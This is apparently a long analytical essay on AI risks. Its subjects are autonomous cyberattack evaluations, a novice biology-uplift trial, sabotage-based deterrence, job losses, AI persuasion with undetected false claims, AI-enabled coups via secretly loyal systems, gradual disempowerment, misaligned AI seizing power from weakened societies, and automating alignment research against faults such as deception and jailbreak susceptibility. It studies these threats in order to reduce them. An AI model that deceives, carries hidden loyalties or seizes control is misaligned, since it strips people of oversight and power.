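The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can complete a long cyberattack by themselves. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a network. In April 2026 a model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

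Ten attempts are too few to say how much better the newer version was. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. It matters more that a model could finish at all, because a long attack requires high reliability. Suppose every step is equally hard and a single failure ends the attempt. A model then has to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% to finish 60%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of completed attacks. Under the same assumptions, a defender who made each step fail 7% of the time would cut the success rate to about 10%.

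Real attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, provided that early failures do not alert anyone. On a real network, early failures might alert defenders, so the test results do not translate directly into a number of successful crimes.

### Attacks on American water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that Braham's treatment plant went offline and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth lost contact with two water towers but ran its system by hand. Braham's plant was back within a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026).

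Nobody has confirmed that the Minnesota attackers used AI, and their identity was still uncertain in late August. Two hacking groups with links to Iran had claimed responsibility, and *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that such groups were suspected of the wider series of attacks on water systems. But Mondaq points out that the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency named no country or group in their public warning.

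The attackers may not have needed AI. The FBI described a simple pattern in which hackers reached control devices that utilities had left exposed to the internet, then changed the passwords to lock out the operators. One of the two groups that claimed the Minnesota attack had been breaking into similar devices since 2023.

AI may still be making such attacks easier. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports the federal cybersecurity agency's count of more than 100 water systems attacked that month. It also quotes a security executive on an August warning from five federal agencies that attackers were using AI to write working code against a common type of industrial controller. This makes it possible that AI was involved in Minnesota, but it is not evidence that it was.

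### How much damage a cyberattack could do

The July attacks did limited damage, though some utilities elsewhere lost water pressure or had to tell residents to boil their water. Minnesota's towns coped partly because staff could run equipment by hand, and because state and federal agencies helped contain the attack. A much larger attack would spread that help more thinly, since every affected town would need the same specialists and spare parts at once.

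Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that attackers have a lasting advantage against water and power systems. Many of these systems run software that has gone without security fixes for years or decades, because operators can't shut them down for an update or the software's maker has gone out of business. AI could search for these weaknesses and attack many places at once. Some of the damage would outlast the attack, since a power grid's large transformers can take years to replace.

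A power failure lasting months could kill many people as hospitals, heating and water supplies stopped working. It would still be intermediate harm if other countries could send equipment and the affected country could rebuild. Cyberattacks are most likely to lead to permanent harm by starting a war or by disabling a country's defences during one.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, were recruited from the Boston area and had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless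 virus.

Hong and colleagues randomly chose 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 69% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about which pieces of DNA to use, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

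The trial can't rule out that AI makes a real difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. So few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. For beginners using mid-2025 models, a very large boost is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

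Unlike the participants, real attackers would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join all the steps together. But they could also take longer than eight weeks, learn to use AI better than the participants did, and use newer models.

The trial's most serious limit is the age of the models it tested. The last session took place in August 2025, and by the time the paper came out in February 2026, developers had moved on to newer systems. A race makes biological risk harder to judge because a developer that waited for a trial like this before each release would fall months behind any rival that didn't.

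### Why a warning can be right after a trial finds little

AI developers continue to treat biology as dangerous. Anthropic, for example, limits who can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has weaker biological safeguards. These limits are consistent with the finding that beginners with AI did no better than beginners without it, because they cover a newer model and apply to everyone, not just beginners.

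Experts may gain more from AI than novices do. Hong and colleagues suggest that a trained biologist can spot a wrong answer that a beginner might miss, and can ask a better question. The most worrying user may therefore be a capable scientist who lacks one part of the necessary knowledge, and a trial with beginners reveals little about such a person.

A small effect can also matter a great deal when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of someone deliberately starting a pandemic is 1 in 10,000 each year and that the pandemic would kill 10 million people. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, it would add an average of 400 deaths a year, concentrated in a rare disaster. A trial of 153 people is too small to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

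The two also answer different questions. Hong and colleagues asked whether AI had clearly helped, while a developer deciding whether to release a model has to ask whether it can safely assume that AI won't help. A range of 0.74 to 2.62 justifies answering "no" to both questions. This is a reason for caution, but not evidence that an AI-assisted pandemic is likely.

### How large a deliberate pandemic could be

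In 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group with access to AI could do far more harm with a pathogen. Unlike gas, a pathogen makes copies of itself, so a small release can become a worldwide disaster before anyone develops a treatment.

Europe eventually recovered from the Black Death, which killed about half its population. A modern society might find recovery harder in some ways, since it depends on specialists to run its power stations and supply its food, but it also understands how diseases spread. A pathogen could probably cause permanent catastrophe only if natural immunity could not stop it. Some leading biologists have called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life,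 because immune systems might fail to recognise them.

### Sabotage between states

Competition between states adds another danger, since a government may attack to stop a rival from winning. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They expect states to sabotage any rival that is close to building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone may die, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else.

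Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in return. If every state expects rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, none has much reason to make one, so superintelligence arrives later. Rivals could escalate from spying to secret sabotage, then to open cyberattacks on data centres, physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think sabotage is easy enough that mutual assured AI malfunction already exists between the leading AI states.

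Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that governments would act. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not stop a project. The two leading AI states, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that appears harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

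The case for attacking a rival's AI project depends heavily on how dangerous a government believes the project is. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks the project has a 30% chance of ending in its own country's destruction or defeat. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project, and the government considers a nuclear war just as bad as losing to the rival's AI. Attacking then lowers the total danger if its chance of starting a nuclear war is below about 18%. If the government instead puts the project's danger at 5%, the limit falls to about 2.6%. Disbelief in superintelligence may therefore prevent a war for years, but a single convincing report from a spy could end that disbelief.

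Secrecy is another problem for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that leave few traces, because these cause less diplomatic trouble. But a threat deters people only if they know about it, and a developer whose training run fails may not know whether to blame a rival or a bug, so a government might ignore real sabotage or retaliate for an ordinary fault. They recognise part of the problem and want states to agree in advance on what each kind of attack would mean, and to allow inspections that would help distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services.

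Fear of sabotage could also make states hide their projects or rush to finish them, and either would make the projects less safe. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that building a huge data centre underground to hide it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. This is a good argument against hiding, but states could still be tempted to rush.

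### Other ways a race could lead to war

War could also start without a deliberate attack on an AI project. If armed forces hurry to automate, leaders will have less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker nuclear power might even leave launch decisions to AI, much as the Soviet Union partly automated them with its "dead hand" system. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI built to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that human officials avoided.

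Each side may also misjudge its chances of winning, so both could enter a war expecting to win. Governments can count missiles, but they have no good way to measure how much military strength a rival gains from AI. A country may not know that an enemy has already broken into its computer systems.

AI might also appear to threaten a country's nuclear deterrent by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers that are now hard to track. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence supported them. But a government that believed its missiles were vulnerable might be quick to use them. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a source of tension between the United States and China.

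None of these arguments includes an estimate of how likely war is. Rendall and colleagues rely on history and theory, and they acknowledge that AI could also make war less likely by helping states monitor arms agreements or avoid misunderstandings. They doubt that the United States and China are in an all-out race yet. China does not appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. Talk of a race is still dangerous because it may convince each government that the other has already started one.

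A limited war over Taiwan could kill many thousands of people and cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips, but the world could recover. A large nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people or more, and nobody knows whether civilisation would recover. Even a smaller war would probably make later AI more dangerous, because governments would want military AI quickly and have little patience for testing it.

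### How the harms compare

| Harm | Speed | Reversibility | Ease of tracing to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Minutes to days once it starts | Usually high, though some equipment takes years to replace | Good if the attackers use a model on its developer's servers, poor otherwise |
| Deliberate pandemic | Probably months of preparation, then weeks or months of spread | Societies can probably recover, but nobody can recall a pathogen | Poor, because AI's part may have ended long before the release |
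| War between states | Years of growing tension, then perhaps minutes in a nuclear crisis | High after a limited war, unknown after a large nuclear one | The use of AI weapons may be obvious, but the part played by the race would be disputed |

Anthropic could describe the 2025 spying campaign in detail because the hackers used a model that ran under its control. If they had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no developer would have had records of how they used it. In Minnesota, investigators could examine the damaged systems, but a month later they had not determined who was responsible or whether AI had helped.

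The difficulty of tracing attacks also connects these dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a government may be more willing to launch an AI-assisted attack if it expects to escape blame, and that doubt about who was responsible raises the risk of escalation. A victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

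## Slow harms to work, power and public knowledge, and how harms combine

Besides enabling sudden, deliberate harms such as cyberattacks, AI could weaken a society over years without anyone meaning to do harm, as companies hire fewer people, campaigners use chatbots to win arguments, and a few organisations gain control of the strongest systems. Rushed deployment leaves less time to adjust to these changes. Each might be bearable alone, but they may make one another worse.

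### Fewer first jobs

The clearest change in employment so far is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from American firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. That left their employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

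Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people already in them aren't leaving or losing those jobs more often than before.

Remote work may explain much of the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, where beginners are harder to supervise and teach. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are juniors. When both are estimated together, the effect of remote work remains and that of AI mostly disappears. The timing also counts against AI as the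 cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Allowing for it shrank the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations only from 18 percentage points to 15. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap to 9 points, and adding remote work and interest rates left a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. These smaller gaps are hard to interpret because, if AI mainly replaces work that graduates do, allowing for education also removes part of AI's real effect.

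Other evidence is mixed. The gap kept widening until mid-2026 and was largest where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it, a pattern that remote work doesn't obviously predict. A US Census Bureau working paper, *You’re (not) Hired*, finds that early-career employment fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch. But unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed, and EPI's *Class of 2026* cites this as evidence that AI is probably not the cause. The two explanations may also be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work broke junior jobs into routine digital tasks that AI could then take over.

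AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but nobody has established by how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured a causal effect, and none of these studies shows mass unemployment.

### Persuasion by volume

AI systems have become better than skilled people at changing minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

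| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by about 4 points.

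The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants also failed to notice the false claims, as whether they felt a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were wrong. A campaign therefore has little reason to keep its AI accurate unless someone checks. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that an accurate AI could leave people better informed than ordinary political advertising does.

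In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. By then neither had a detectable effect on donations. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a stranger for that long. AI could still matter a great deal just before a vote, or if people talk to the same system every day, but the experiments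 didn't test repeated conversations.

### Seizing power with few helpers

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone uses persuasive AI, the companies that supply it gain influence because they can decide which positions it argues for. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), examines a more direct danger, in which a few people use AI to take over a country.

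Until now, seizing power illegally has required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse or warn someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The plot then has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 60%.

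Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make this possible. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally, even when their orders are illegal. Someone inside a developer could give a system a secret loyalty, which it might then build into its successors. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy.

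This argument is about future systems, and no such coup has happened, but some of the conditions for one are starting to appear. Developers already use new models internally before release, including "helpful-only" models that don't refuse any request. Armies still consist mostly of people, however, so a plotter whose AI could run a ministry would still have to deal with human soldiers.

Competition can push companies to rush, but it also helps keep any one of them from seizing power. If the leading American companies are zero to two months apart, as Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate, none has sole access to the best AI for long. But if AI research sped up tenfold during a takeoff, a two-month lead would equal twenty months of progress at today's pace. Merging rival projects to end the race would remove the competitors who could check the merged project, so it would need other safeguards against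 a coup.

### When harms make each other worse

None of these harms is catastrophic at its present scale, but Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks whether several such harms could become catastrophic by interacting. He makes three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. He tries to show only that this is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely. He assumes that AI changes the world slowly enough for people to follow and that no AI system sets out to conquer it.

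The second claim carries most of the argument. Bales suggests four ways in which harm from AI could leave a society less able to deal with its next problem:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience.
- Rich people can buy protection from the damage, so the people with most power to act have least reason to.
- False information leaves people unable to agree on what is wrong.

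There is some evidence that emergencies use up the capacity to deal with other problems. During the worst periods of Covid, Britain's hospitals had little room for anything else. But harms can do more damage together than they would separately and still fall far short of a catastrophe. Much depends on whether the damage keeps causing more damage.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each unit of damage weakens a society enough to cause a further *r* units, and those cause more in turn. If *r* is below 1, each original unit leads to 1/(1 − *r*) units in total. The total is twice the original damage if *r* is 0.5 and ten times if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the damage keeps growing until something changes. Two people could therefore agree on all four of Bales's mechanisms and still disagree sharply about the danger, because one thinks *r* is 0.3 and the other thinks it is close to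 1. Nobody has measured *r*, and it would differ between countries and over time.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) draws a related distinction in *Two types of AI existential risk*. A decisive risk is a sudden overwhelming event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived. In that case, investigators who studied only the final shock would miss most of the cause.

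Bales describes three routes from interacting harms to permanent catastrophe. A few people could gain lasting control, AI systems could end up making the important decisions with no one able to stop them, or misaligned AI could seize power from a society too divided to resist. On the last route, the AI would need less ability than against a healthy society, especially if people had already put it in charge of weapons or essential services. This makes the polycrisis argument relevant even to people who worry only about AI takeover.

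### Institutions that no longer need people

The route through AI decision-making doesn't require a visible crisis. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies while everything appeared to be running well. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers.
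2. AI becomes able to do more of this work, and does it better or more cheaply. An organisation that refuses to use it falls behind its competitors.
3. As institutions depend less on people, strikes, resignations and refusals to cooperate lose their force. Votes and laws remain, but people have less power to defend them.
4. Institutions increasingly pursue goals that don't require people to do well, and use their influence to change the rules in their favour. By the time most people object, they have no practical way to reverse the change.

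Every AI system in this account could do exactly what its owner wants. Bales adds that AI may be especially good at pursuing easily measured targets, such as economic output, even when people's lives get no better.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of the first and third steps. Many have autocratic governments, and one common explanation is that a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes has less reason to listen to them. But Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong. Retired people also keep their pensions and political influence, but they are protected by workers who expect to retire one day. An economy that needed hardly any workers would lose that protection.

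The argument is more convincing about incentives than about timing. Total employment is still growing in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample, so the second step has barely begun there. If it goes much further, countries could protect people's influence by spreading ownership of AI or strengthening voting rights, but they would have to do so while governments still depended on their people.

### One chain from lost jobs to more automation

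How might several of these harms combine in practice? Take a rich democracy where companies adopt AI quickly and hire far fewer graduates.

Reasonable evidence supports the first step in this chain, but it doesn't show that AI is the only cause. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites official American figures of 5.6% unemployment and 42% underemployment among recent graduates in the second quarter of 2026. The chain would stop here if AI created enough new work for beginners, or if firms found better ways to train them. Lambert and Schindler think better management could fix the remote-work part of the problem.

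Job losses could in turn lead to distrust of the government. According to Fortune (2026), 81% of Generation Z told the pollster Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, and Gallup found that young Americans' enthusiasm for AI had fallen from 36% to 27% in a year. These polls measured feelings about AI, which may not turn into distrust of the state. Bales cites historical work by Peter Turchin, and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, on how inequality produces ambitious people who feel shut out and turn against those in power. Unemployed graduates fit that description, and they could be angry even if they were wrong about the cause of their trouble. Generous unemployment support, or a government that visibly took the problem seriously, might keep their trust.

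Suppose it doesn't, and the government becomes weaker. People resist new taxes, ignore official advice and elect a parliament that can't agree on a budget, so public agencies lose experienced staff. The evidence for this link is mostly theoretical and historical. The opposite can also happen, since governments often gain power in an emergency, and AI could make a depleted agency more effective. Bales accepts that AI might strengthen some states and weaken others.

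Then hackers attack the country's hospitals and water supply. The 2017 WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, but the service recovered. Minnesota's towns could fall back on manual operation and outside help. In this imagined country, fewer people know how to run the equipment, and the agencies that would help are short of staff. Some residents don't believe the warning to boil their water because an AI account has spent an hour telling them it is a hoax. A weaker state would plausibly handle an attack worse, though the damage could still be small if private companies or allied governments stepped in.

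In the last link, the failure leads to more automation. Officials conclude that people responded too slowly. They can't hire enough specialists, and a company offers an AI system that will take over the work at once. No study supports this link directly, and the public might instead demand less AI. If the officials buy the system, more people lose their jobs and fewer learn to run the water plant by hand. This restarts the chain, and the country is more dependent on AI when the next attack comes.

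The whole scenario is unlikely to happen as described, but the loop in it is the main worry. If each round does less damage than the last, the country recovers after a bad decade, but if the damage grows, recovery gets harder the longer people wait.

### Shocks that societies have survived

History gives a good reason to doubt the accumulative argument. Industrial societies have survived world wars, depressions, pandemics and the disappearance of most farm work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in earlier waves of new technology, people stayed employed and their real wages rose because human abilities are general enough for workers to move to other work.

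That explanation also shows how AI might be different. If AI learns the new jobs as quickly as people do, workers may have nowhere to move. Earlier societies also had decades to build schools, unions and welfare systems, often after much misery, while a rush could compress the change into a few years. These replies make past success a weaker guide, particularly for the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though they don't show that societies will fail to adapt.

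Another objection is that harms can offset one another. As Bales admits, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage. A cyberattack on data centres could slow the automation that was taking people's jobs, and people who distrust everything online are harder to fool with propaganda, though also harder to warn. Bales replies that he is studying scenarios in which things go badly wrong, where he expects harmful interactions to dominate. That is a fair way to explore a danger, but it can't show how likely the danger is, because it leaves out the cases that would lower the estimate.

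The argument is also hard to test, because a believer can count every bad event as part of the accumulation and every calm year as a time when pressure was building. But some of its predictions could turn out false. If harms wear down the capacity to respond, a town that has recently been through other emergencies should take longer to recover from a cyberattack of a given size, whereas if harms mainly teach people to cope, it should recover faster. A few years of government records would test the argument better than another scenario could. They could cover how long it takes to restore services after each attack, how many plants can still run without computers, and whether people follow official warnings.

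### The harms that would most hinder recovery

Recovery requires people who can notice that something is wrong, agree on a response and carry it out. By that standard, concentration of power is the most dangerous of the early harms. The people who benefit from it have a reason to prevent any correction, and AI surveillance or automated forces would help them do it. Engineers repairing a damaged power grid wouldn't normally face that kind of resistance. Bales also suggests paying particular attention to concentrated power, because it is central to the routes to catastrophe he describes.

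Damage to public knowledge probably ranks next, because it can make people overlook every other harm or blame the wrong cause. One reason not to rank it higher is that the persuasive effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded quickly, and people who forget most of a false argument within months can still change their minds. Constant contact with persuasive AI might remove that protection.

A country that loses only jobs keeps its institutions and wealth, and its government can replace lost income quickly, but not lost experience. Lambert and Schindler warn that a lasting fall in junior hiring reduces the supply of experienced workers later. If companies stop training beginners now, in ten years fewer people will be able to check an AI system's work or run a water plant without it, and training more people after a crisis has begun would take years.

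## Using early AI to speed up safety research

If competition leaves too little time for safety research, one remedy is to have AI do some of it. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments, and they could use the same models to look for ways to make later ones safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for this in detail in two essays in 2025.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's argument rests on two feedback loops. In the first, developers use AI to build more capable AI, which helps them build even more capable AI. In the second, they use AI they can already handle safely to improve their safety work, which lets them safely use more capable AI to improve it further. The aim is for the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it until safety catches up.

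The safety loop includes more than laboratory research. AI could help people judge how dangerous a new system is by designing tests and forecasting its abilities. It could help rivals slow down together by finding deals that suit both sides and ways to check that neither is cheating. It could also strengthen the outside world's defences. But Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use, meaning research on how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend and how to monitor them in case they don't.

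He worries most that vast numbers of fast AI workers will improve capability while safety still depends on a few slow human experts. He thinks this would probably end in disaster unless safety turns out to need little work or developers hold back a great deal.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith proposes an intermediate goal of building AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. At this stage, developers would only need to get trustworthy work from an AI researcher of roughly human ability, which is probably much easier than making a superintelligence safe. If people could make a superintelligence safe unaided, they could also reach this goal, and they would then have a great deal of fast help with the remaining work.

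### The sweet spot

The plan requires systems that are capable enough to transform safety work but could not overpower humanity if they tried. Carlsmith calls this range the "sweet spot". Its upper end depends on precautions as well as capability, since stronger defenses might stop a model that could otherwise seize control. He proposes reaching the sweet spot, staying there as long as possible, learning to get the best work out of the systems, and doing an enormous amount of safety research before moving beyond it.

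He calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AI in this zone could still do safety research, but people would be relying on it to choose not to overpower them.

If the political will for slowing down is fixed, Carlsmith sees a case for saving it for the sweet spot, because AI labour makes each month gained there more productive. But he doubts that it is fixed. Early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving companies and governments practice. People also have good reason to distrust anyone who races towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment.

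### Why the order of automation matters

Much depends on which kind of research AI speeds up first, as an invented example shows. Suppose dangerous capability needs 24 months of work at human speed and adequate safety needs 30. Without AI's help, the safety work finishes six months too late. Now suppose AI can make either kind of work four times faster.

| When AI speeds up the work | Dangerous capability arrives | Adequate safety arrives |
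|---|---|---|
| Never | Month 24 | Month 30 |
| Both from month 12 | Month 15 | Month 16.5 |
| Capability from month 9, safety from month 12 | Month 12.75 | Month 16.5 |
| Safety from month 9, capability from month 12 | Month 15 | Month 14.25 |

Safety is ready in time only in the last row. A two-month head start would be just enough. Without any head start, AI would have to speed up safety work sixfold instead of fourfold.

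If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, the most capable systems will be just as far past the danger point when safety is ready as they would have been without automation. The delay falls from six months to six weeks, but capability research gets as far in those six weeks as it used to in six months. People also have less time to notice the danger.

The example also supports Carlsmith's point about when to slow down. Suppose safety and capability research both speed up once capability research has done 12 months of work. A six-week pause in capability research at that point closes the gap, because AI is already helping with safety research. The same pause at month 6 would still leave safety research about five weeks late.

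### A safety tax that changes along the way

Researchers sometimes call the extra effort needed to make a technology safe a "safety tax". Early AI systems could change the size of this tax for later ones. The tax falls if early systems become good at safety research before capability research, and rises if the order is reversed. They might also help rivals agree to make the extra effort together, even when the tax is high. Most technologies offer little help of this kind. Better solar panels, for example, don't help engineers do research or governments sign treaties.

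The tax may be highest for systems that are moderately more capable than people. Systems of about human ability would struggle to build a rival power base or run a secret laboratory with enough computing power to compete. Systems far beyond human ability would be very dangerous if misaligned, but by then earlier systems might have worked out much of the theory of how to make them safe. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others, so this is the stage when capability research is most likely to get far ahead of safety research.

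That is a judgement about systems nobody has built, and a new kind of AI could make the old safety methods useless. But if it is roughly right, a developer can't estimate how much effort safety will take later from how little it takes with today's models.

### AI researchers and ten known faults

The best experimental evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in other models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

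For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before testing it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their findings. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. Several tests measured each fault, and a method scored zero unless it improved the model on all of them. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

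The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly still worked when another AI questioned the trained models over several turns. Improvements from optimising against only one test did not carry over to others, so the agents depended on people to supply a good range of tests.

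Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and no chance to test or revise it. On three of the faults, the human ideas were easy to beat because none of them both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities.

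The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150 attempts. If all the methods were equally good and luck typically moved a score by 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. The unseen test is better evidence because Chen and colleagues did not use its scores to choose the leading methods.

The comparison does show that the agents can try far more ideas than people can. The AI cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Giving an agent a human idea to start from made no difference to the results. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the measures, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

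In an early trial, Chen and colleagues also had a slightly weaker model help align a stronger one, as the safety loop requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the new model's score on that audit, while Anthropic's full training had to make the model safe in many other ways. The trial did not test whether improvements like these would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

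### AI researchers and open questions

Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given unfamiliar data. Agents had six days and $3,000 of AI use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

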